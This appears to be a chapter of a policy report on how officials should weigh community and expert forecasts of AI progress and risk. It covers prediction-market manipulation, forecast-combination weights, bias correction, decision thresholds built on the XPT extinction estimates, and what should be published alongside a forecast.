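Once officials pay attention to a forecast, other people have a reason to manipulate it. This can be cheap on a market with few traders. Suppose a contract pays a dollar if human-level AI arrives within ten years, and it trades at 10 cents. Someone who wants the public to expect rapid progress could push the price to 30 cents by buying, say, 25,000 shares at an average of 20 cents, for a total of $5,000. If 10% was the right probability, the shares are worth $2,500, so the expected loss is $2,500, which is trivial for a company trying to raise billions.

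Other traders can profit by correcting the price. If the market puts the chance of an event at 30% when it is really 10%, they can pay 70 cents for a "no" share worth 90 cents, an expected gain of 29%. If the contract settles next month, they will buy quickly. If it settles in ten years, the gain is only about 2.5% a year, less than many safe investments pay. False prices can therefore last longest on the long-range questions that matter most for AI policy.

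Unpaid platforms are vulnerable in a different way, through false accounts. A median is hard to move when a thousand people have answered, but on a question with 10 honest forecasters, anyone with 11 false accounts can set it to any value. Platforms can defend against this by checking identities and giving less weight to accounts without a track record.

Trading on inside information is a problem for prediction markets even though it makes some forecasts more accurate. An employee at an AI company who knows that a model will come out this month can buy shares for 20 cents that will soon pay a dollar, and these purchases raise the market's estimate of the probability of a release. Officials who use that estimate may benefit, but the employee's profit comes from other traders, who will leave if they keep losing to insiders. The market will then forecast poorly on questions that insiders know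 nothing about. The trades may also reveal a company's plans to its competitors.

The greater danger is that a trader can change the result, as in the scandal over temperature readings. An employee who has bet that a model will pass a safety test by June has a reason to make the test easier or overlook a failure. AI companies can forbid their staff to bet on such questions, and markets can refuse to list questions that a few employees could decide. The safest course for a government is not to subsidise cash markets on safety test results.

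### Who speaks for the public

Forecasting communities are unelected and do not resemble the people who bear the risks, even when they are honest and accurate. The Good Judgment Project's volunteers were mostly male graduates, and most of AI Digest's respondents had a background in AI. Funding is also concentrated. Open Philanthropy helped to start INFER, commissioned a Metaculus contest on AI and supplied some of the experts for the Forecasting Research Institute's long debate about AI risk. A minister who consults several of these projects may be hearing from the same social circle each time, though this does not show that the forecasts are wrong. Sarma and colleagues warn that forecasting communities and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can lead them to make the same errors.

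One defence of the forecasters is that officials already rely on forecasts from unelected people. Karger observes that recent debates about AI policy, including hearings in Congress, rest on an unstated assumption that the risks are large enough to matter. Company leaders and lobbyists supply many of the guesses behind these debates, and they rarely give numbers that anyone can score. Writing the numbers down at least lets the public see the assumptions behind a policy and object to them.

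A government needs more than a probability to decide which risks are worth taking. Sarma and colleagues point out that two decision-makers can accept the same forecast and still choose differently, because they have different aims and a different tolerance for harm. For example, someone who lives near a laboratory and someone who owns shares in it may agree that an accident has a 1% chance but disagree about whether to allow the work, and forecasting skill doesn't give anyone special authority to settle that disagreement.

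People also make value judgements earlier, when they choose which questions to ask. A platform with fifty questions about benchmark scores and none about wrongly refused welfare claims directs officials' attention towards benchmark scores, however accurate its forecasts are. After hearing from the people affected, a parliamentary committee could choose which harms and policies it wants forecasts on and leave forecasters to estimate the probabilities.

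## How much weight a community forecast should carry

An analyst advising a parliamentary committee may have forecasts of the same event from a volunteer platform, a panel of experts, a group of superforecasters and an AI system. If the forecasts differ, the analyst has to decide how much weight to give each. No single set of weights suits every question, because a group that predicts next year's test scores well may have no record on epidemics.

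### Sort the question first

Most of what officials ask about AI falls into four types:

| Type of question | Record so far | Trend line | Weights to start from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores in a year or two | Experts and superforecasters too low, volunteers close for 2025 | Usually available | Equal, with the trend as one more source |
| Adoption and revenue | Much too low on revenue, slightly too low on use at work | Available but short | Equal, with the trend as one more source |
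| Misuse thresholds | Too late on the virology test, too high on the laboratory trial | Rarely available | Equal, with a wide range |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | None | None | None from data, so test the decision against each source |

An overall score can hide errors that point in opposite directions, as Le found with political and weather prices. *Time-Varying Favorite-Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets* (2026) warns that even within one subject, errors on unlikely temperatures can mask errors on likely ones, and that mixing forecasts made at different times before the event obscures the errors further. To judge a forecast of next year's benchmark scores, the analyst should therefore check how well the same group forecast other benchmark scores about a year ahead. They should also leave out questions whose deadlines have not passed, to avoid the bias Lehmann described.

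The analyst should next calculate a trend line from the data the group had on the day it answered. The median XPT forecast did not beat trend extrapolation, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. If a group has never beaten the trend on a type of question, the analyst should start from the trend and read the group's reasons for expecting something else. A good reason can still justify departing from the trend, since no sensible trend line would have predicted the 2022 jump in mathematics scores.

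### Why equal weights are hard to beat

Bates and Granger's formula gives the best weights for two sources if the analyst knows the size of their errors and how strongly those errors are correlated. In practice, the analyst has to estimate both from a short record. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of over fifty years of research, reports that a simple average often does better than weights estimated in more sophisticated ways. Economists call this the "forecast combination puzzle".

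An invented example shows how equal weights can beat estimated ones. Suppose that experts' forecasts of benchmark scores have a typical error of 10 points and superforecasters' a typical error of 11, with an error correlation of 0.7. The best weights, 66% for the experts and 34% for the superforecasters, give a typical error of 9.60 points. Equal weights give 9.68. An analyst who estimated the weights from 20 settled questions would do worse, with a typical error of about 9.9, because with so few questions the superforecasters' estimated weight could easily come out at 10% or 60%. Estimated weights would catch up with equal ones only after nearly 60 unrelated questions, and the XPT has 38 settled questions.

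Equal weights do so well here because the combined error hardly changes near the best weights. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) concludes more generally that two sets of weights must be "surprisingly disparate" before the resulting forecasts differ meaningfully. If experts predict a score of 80% and volunteers 70%, reducing the experts' weight from 60% to 40% lowers the combined forecast from 76% to 74%, a difference that matters to few decisions.

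Weights estimated from past data can also go out of date. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) notes that they become unstable when the process behind the data changes, as it does in AI whenever developers find a new way to improve their models.

Equal weights are a mistake if one source is far less accurate than the other. With typical errors of 10 and 15 points and a correlation of 0.2, estimated weights would overtake equal ones after only about eight unrelated questions. To allow for both situations, the analyst can start from equal weights and move away from them as evidence builds up:

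weight = (n × estimated weight + 50 × equal weight) / (n + 50)

Here n is the number of unrelated settled questions. If these questions suggest a weight of 10% for the superforecasters, the formula gives them 39% when n is 20 and 18% when n is 200. The figure of 50 is a judgement that suits two sources about as similar as those in the first example. A lower figure would suit sources that differ more.

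The correlation between sources' errors is even harder to estimate than the size of the errors. With 20 questions, a true correlation of 0.7 could easily look like 0.4 or 0.9. *Forecast combinations* reports that weights based only on each source's past errors have usually done better than weights that also use estimated correlations. The correlation is still useful for finding duplicates. If two panels share many members and almost always miss in the same direction, the analyst should treat them as one source and split its weight between them. The analyst should do the same with Metaculus and an AI system that is given the Metaculus forecast before it answers.

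Some sources don't belong in the average. In Wilson's summer contest, a team of the ten best bots nearly matched the professionals, while a team of all 274 did far worse. *Forecast combinations* describes a method that removes near-duplicates and forecasts less accurate than a simple benchmark. But it also cites a case in which a source that had added nothing became the best one after conditions changed, while the former best failed badly. A source with a poor record on only a few questions should therefore usually keep a small weight rather than be dropped.

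### Correcting a bias without overcorrecting

If a group's forecasts have been too low on every recent benchmark, adding the average error to its next forecast may overcorrect. The past errors may have been partly luck, and the group may have already learned from them.

*Winning by Peeking* (2026), a paper on software that searches for statistical models, gives an example of the first problem from Polymarket, where the software was originally meant to forecast events. Among 160 settled contracts priced at roughly 55% or less, the prices implied that 60 events would happen, and 50 did. This fits a bias that researchers have found in betting markets for decades, the tendency to overpay for unlikely outcomes. However, the paper concludes that even its full sample of 178 contracts is too small to establish the bias. No forecasting group has nearly that many settled benchmark questions, although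 the errors in forecasts about AI have been larger and more consistent.

There is also good evidence that forecasters have learned from their mistakes. The Forecasting Research Institute found that by spring 2026, superforecasters expected faster progress on software tasks than experts did. Todd, who had also corrected earlier mistakes, predicted that the time horizon on METR's software tasks would be six hours at the end of 2026. That was twice what most of the panel expected, and in October it seemed on track. Adjusting these newer forecasts for the old error would correct the same mistake twice.

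The most relevant evidence of whether a group's bias continues is how well it has forecast since learning of its errors. If none of those later forecasts has resolved, the analyst should correct for only part of the past error. Suppose a group was 15 points too low on five benchmarks and now predicts 60% on a sixth. If two new models caused most of the five misses, the misses count as about two surprises. The analyst might raise the central forecast only to 65%, because the bias may not continue, and extend the upper end of the range beyond 75% in case it does.

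Errors on one type of question don't justify correcting forecasts on another. Todd's benchmark forecasts were too low, but the only forecast Todd thinks may prove too high was about revenue. The superforecasters' record on mathematics tests also doesn't justify multiplying their estimate of extinction risk by some factor. Their estimate stayed far below the experts' even when they assumed that AGI would exist by 2070.

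### A decision that depends on the weights

In the XPT, the superforecasters' median probability of AI causing human extinction by 2100 was 0.38%, and the AI experts' was 3%. The simple average of the two is 1.69%, and the geometric mean of odds gives 1.07%.

Whether the difference matters depends on the decision. A simple rule is to act if the cost is lower than the probability of the event multiplied by the avoidable loss, meaning the part of the loss that the action would prevent. Suppose a government values the loss from extinction at $1,000 trillion, and a proposed safety programme would prevent one in a thousand of the ways it could happen. The avoidable loss is then $1 trillion. These figures are invented, but they show where the weights matter:

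| Cost of the programme | Superforecasters, 0.38% | Geometric mean of odds, 1.07% | Simple average, 1.69% | Experts, 3% | Weight on experts needed to justify it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 billion | Act | Act | Act | Act | None |
| $8 billion | Don't act | Act | Act | Act | 16% |
| $14 billion | Don't act | Don't act | Act | Act | 39% |
| $25 billion | Don't act | Don't act | Don't act | Act | 81% |
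| $40 billion | Don't act | Don't act | Don't act | Don't act | No weight is enough |

The last column is for a weighted average of the two probabilities. If the programme costs less than $3.8 billion, the government should go ahead whichever group it trusts. If it costs more than $30 billion, neither median justifies it. The choice of weights changes the decision only between those figures, and even there the analyst doesn't need an exact weight. At $8 billion, the programme is justified if the experts deserve more than 16% of the weight. It would take strong evidence to give them less than that, and no such evidence exists. At $25 billion, the programme's supporters would have to explain why the experts deserve more than 81%.

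At $14 billion, the decision depends on which average the analyst uses. *Average probabilities, not log odds*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues for the simple average when one of the sources is right and nobody knows which. Someone who thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 0.38% or 3% faces an overall risk of 1.69%, and decisions depend on probabilities, not on odds. The post also shows that the geometric mean of the odds can produce inconsistent answers. If three experts each give 50% to a different one of three rival outcomes and 25% to each of the other two, the geometric mean gives each outcome 32.5%, which adds up to less than 100% even though one of them must happen.

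A commenter replied that the median and the geometric mean of odds have consistently beaten the simple average on Metaculus' yes-or-no questions. That is a good reason to use one of them for ordinary questions, where most forecasters have different pieces of the same evidence. The superforecasters and experts in the XPT seem to hold rival views of how the world works, so the simple average fits the extinction question better. An analyst who uses it should still tell the minister that the other method would reverse the advice if the cost is between about $11 billion and $17 billion.

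The estimate of how well the programme works can matter more than either choice. If the programme would prevent one in a hundred extinctions instead of one in a thousand, every threshold rises tenfold, which is more than the gap between the two groups. Forecasters disagree publicly about the risk, but officials may accept a much less reliable guess about the programme's effectiveness without noticing.

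### Why the gap should reach the minister

If the analyst reports only "1.7%", the minister can't tell whether every source supports the decision or whether it depends on how much weight each source gets. If both groups had forecast 1.7%, a $14 billion programme would have passed the test whichever group the minister trusted.

The gap also makes it valuable to find out which group is right. At a probability of 1.69%, the $14 billion programme has an expected benefit of $16.9 billion, a net gain of $2.9 billion. Suppose each group is equally likely to be right, and research could reveal which one is before the government decides. If the experts are right, the government funds the programme and gains $16 billion on average. If the superforecasters are right, it doesn't fund the programme and gains nothing. The expected gain is then $8 billion, which is $5.1 billion more than without the research,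 so the research would be worth up to that amount, provided that waiting costs nothing. If both groups had said 1.69%, the same research would be worth nothing. Nobody knows how to settle this dispute, but a laboratory trial can settle part of a dispute about misuse for far less money.

The differences within each group are even larger. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) point out in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that a quarter of the XPT's AI experts put the extinction risk at 0.25% or less and another quarter put it at 12% or more. The superforecasters' median falls inside that range. In the example, 0.25% would justify spending up to $2.5 billion and 12% up to $120 billion. An official who hears only that "experts say 3%" would think the experts agree far more than they do.

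### Whose forecast to follow

An official could defer to one group instead of averaging. Superforecasters have the strongest evidence of general forecasting skill, because organisers chose them for their measured accuracy. Narayanan and Kapoor distrust all estimates of extinction risk, but they think officials who insist on using one should prefer the superforecasters' estimates, since past research found that domain experts forecast less well. Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) weaken that argument, because its experts were about as accurate as the superforecasters overall and more accurate on AI questions.

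Domain experts understand how AI systems work and hear about new results sooner than amateur forecasters do. AI is also harder for outsiders to follow than elections or wars, and it offers fewer past cases. But the experts' record before the current boom was poor. Sarma and colleagues cite a study of 95 predictions of AI timelines in which experts' forecasts were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from past failed predictions. Forecasting a catastrophe also requires judging how governments, armies and companies would respond, and an AI researcher may know no more about that than a superforecaster does.

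A third option is to follow people who specialise in forecasting AI and have done well recently, such as Todd or the *AI 2027* team. Their record is on AI itself, and Hickman (2024), who works for Metaculus but was writing in a personal capacity, argues in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* that people whom AI progress keeps surprising deserve less trust when they call it hype. This is probably the best argument for deferring to anyone on benchmark questions. However, the record covers only a couple of years of fast progress, and whoever comes top of a large survey does so partly by luck. Even a strong forecaster's errors can change direction within a year, as Ajeya Cotra's did.

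Pooling everyone's forecasts avoids having to pick a single source, and the XPT's median forecast was much more accurate than its typical participant's. A pool is also harder for one lobby to capture. But pooling can't remove an error that all the members share, and adding weak or duplicate sources makes the pool worse. For questions with a settled record, the best choice is a pool of a few sources that have passed the screens, with nearly equal weights and the trend line included.

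Narayanan and Kapoor would give extinction forecasts no role in public policy. They argue that insurers can estimate accident risks from past accidents, and astronomers can calculate the risk of a giant asteroid from the frequency of smaller ones and the physics of impact, but AI has no comparable past events and no reliable theory. The blogger titotal adds, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, that the trend in deaths from AI so far would probably imply a tiny risk of extinction, but that trend would describe today's systems, not the future ones people worry about.

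They also argue that a good record can't show who is right about tiny risks. Two forecasters might both know the true probability of every event they forecast and differ only in that one never gives a probability below 1%. If they answer different questions, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0% and 100%, it would take around a hundred million questions to identify the better forecaster with the log score, and around a trillion with the Brier score.

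Those enormous numbers come largely from the set-up. If both forecasters answered the same thousand questions, all about events with probabilities spread evenly below 1%, the cautious one would expect ten events, but only about five would happen. That difference would often be enough to expose the bias. Researchers could run such a test with rare but ordinary events, and officials should want to see the results before they rely on anyone's estimate of a 0.4% risk. The test would not show whether skill at forecasting ordinary rare events carries over to forecasting extinction.

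Hickman replies that officials can't avoid probabilities by refusing to write them down. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that governments should choose policies that help "even if the risk is negligible", and readers may take "negligible" to mean anything from one in a billion to one in fifty. Numbers also make it easier to see when forecasters change their minds. On Metaculus, the community's probability of a Russian invasion of Ukraine rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February 2022, two weeks before the invasion. News articles from the same weeks included confident predictions that Russia would not attack. This forecast was useful, but the question had a deadline about a year away, and forecasters could watch troops gathering at the border, whereas they have no comparable evidence for extinction by 2100.

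Another objection, from a reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, is that if the probabilities are so unreliable, the two can't be confident in their own claim that restricting AI development would be unnecessary or would increase the risk. They had already argued in the essay that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to limit other people's freedom. That is a reasonable principle for a law, but it doesn't help a government decide how much to spend on research or emergency planning, where doing nothing is also a choice. For those decisions, a rough probability with its full range is better than a verbal description of the risk.

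### How strong a forecast each use needs

A forecast that is good enough to start an inquiry may be far too weak to justify a ban. A mistaken ban would do more harm than a needless inquiry, and the people affected by a ban are entitled to a fuller explanation.

One credible source should be enough to trigger a review, because a review takes few resources and officials can stop it at any time. The analyst should therefore look at the highest serious forecast rather than the average. A sudden change in a forecast is often a better trigger than a high number. Sarma and colleagues rate the move towards earlier AI timelines as a robust signal because it appears across surveys, markets and models, but they rate the specific dates low.

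*Setting a capability threshold.* Forecasts can help officials choose the threshold and judge how soon safeguards must be ready, but the safeguards should take effect when a test shows that AI has reached the threshold. Sarma and colleagues suggest reassessing plans when AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks without help, or when it automates more than half of AI research. Officials should time preparation for an early date rather than the median, since a ministry might need ten years to prepare. Assuming AGI arrives before 2100, LEAP's median expert gave a median date of 2050 and a 25% chance of 2039 or earlier. Given the 80% chance that it arrives this century, the overall chance by 2039 is about 20%.

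Officials planning a budget need probabilities for the whole range of outcomes. Giving forecasts equal weight is a sensible start, and officials can partly correct a mistake the following year. Sarma and colleagues consider trends in computing power and investment more reliable than forecasts of economic effects. A labour ministry might therefore keep some of its retraining money in reserve until the job figures change.

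*Justifying a binding restriction.* A law that bans some kinds of model burdens particular people, and Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a government must be able to explain its reasons to them, which it can't do just by citing a forecast of 3%. The case should rest on measured capabilities and a plausible route to harm, with the forecast as supporting evidence. The case is strongest if the law passes the cost test even under the lowest serious estimate. If the law passes only under higher estimates, a temporary rule that expires unless a specified test confirms the danger is easier to defend. An exception may be needed for steps nobody can undo, such as releasing a dangerous model for anyone to download, because waiting for better evidence would mean losing the chance to prevent them.

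AI systems' forecasts should meet the same standards as community forecasts. Alexander notes that researchers don't yet know how far these systems' success on ordinary questions carries over to less traditional ones. Until they do, a system's good record on elections is no reason to give its forecasts extra weight on conditional or long-range questions about AI.

### What to publish with the number

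An official body that publishes a forecast should give enough detail for readers to check and dispute it. Narayanan and Kapoor praise the XPT for explaining its process and publishing forecasters' reasons. They think policymakers should ignore surveys that only ask many researchers for a number and report the combined result. But policymakers shouldn't ignore a survey that also publishes its exact wording and the spread of answers, because it is a usable record of what researchers think.

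For the extinction estimates, a proper entry could look like this:

- *Question:* the full text, including that "extinction" covers any outcome with fewer than 5,000 people alive, and the deadline of 2100.
- *Date:* June to October 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, with no update since.
- *Forecasters:* 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts, whom the organisers recruited. Many of the experts had links to effective altruism.
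- *Forecasts:* medians of 0.38% and 3%. The middle half of the experts ranged from 0.25% to 12%, and a quarter of the superforecasters said 1% or more.
- *Record:* none on extinction. On 38 shorter questions the groups were about equally accurate, and both underestimated AI progress.
- *Method:* separate medians. A simple average of the two gives 1.7% and a geometric mean of odds 1.1%.

An entry on a benchmark or revenue should also show the trend line and any correction for bias, with the original forecast next to the corrected one. For recent forecasts, the body should say how many forecasters used an AI model and whether they saw the community's number before making their own forecasts. It should name whoever paid for the forecast and any forecasters with a financial interest in the result.

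The spread of forecasts deserves as much prominence as the median. LEAP's median forecasts for LiveCodeBench Pro soon proved far too low, but the Forecasting Research Institute reports that a quarter of the superforecasters expected a score of at least 60% by 2030. Officials who saw only the median would not have known that some of the panel expected much faster progress.

After the question resolves, the body should keep the entry online and add the outcome and the forecast's score, or the reason the question was annulled. The next analyst can then use a longer record to decide how much weight to give community forecasts.
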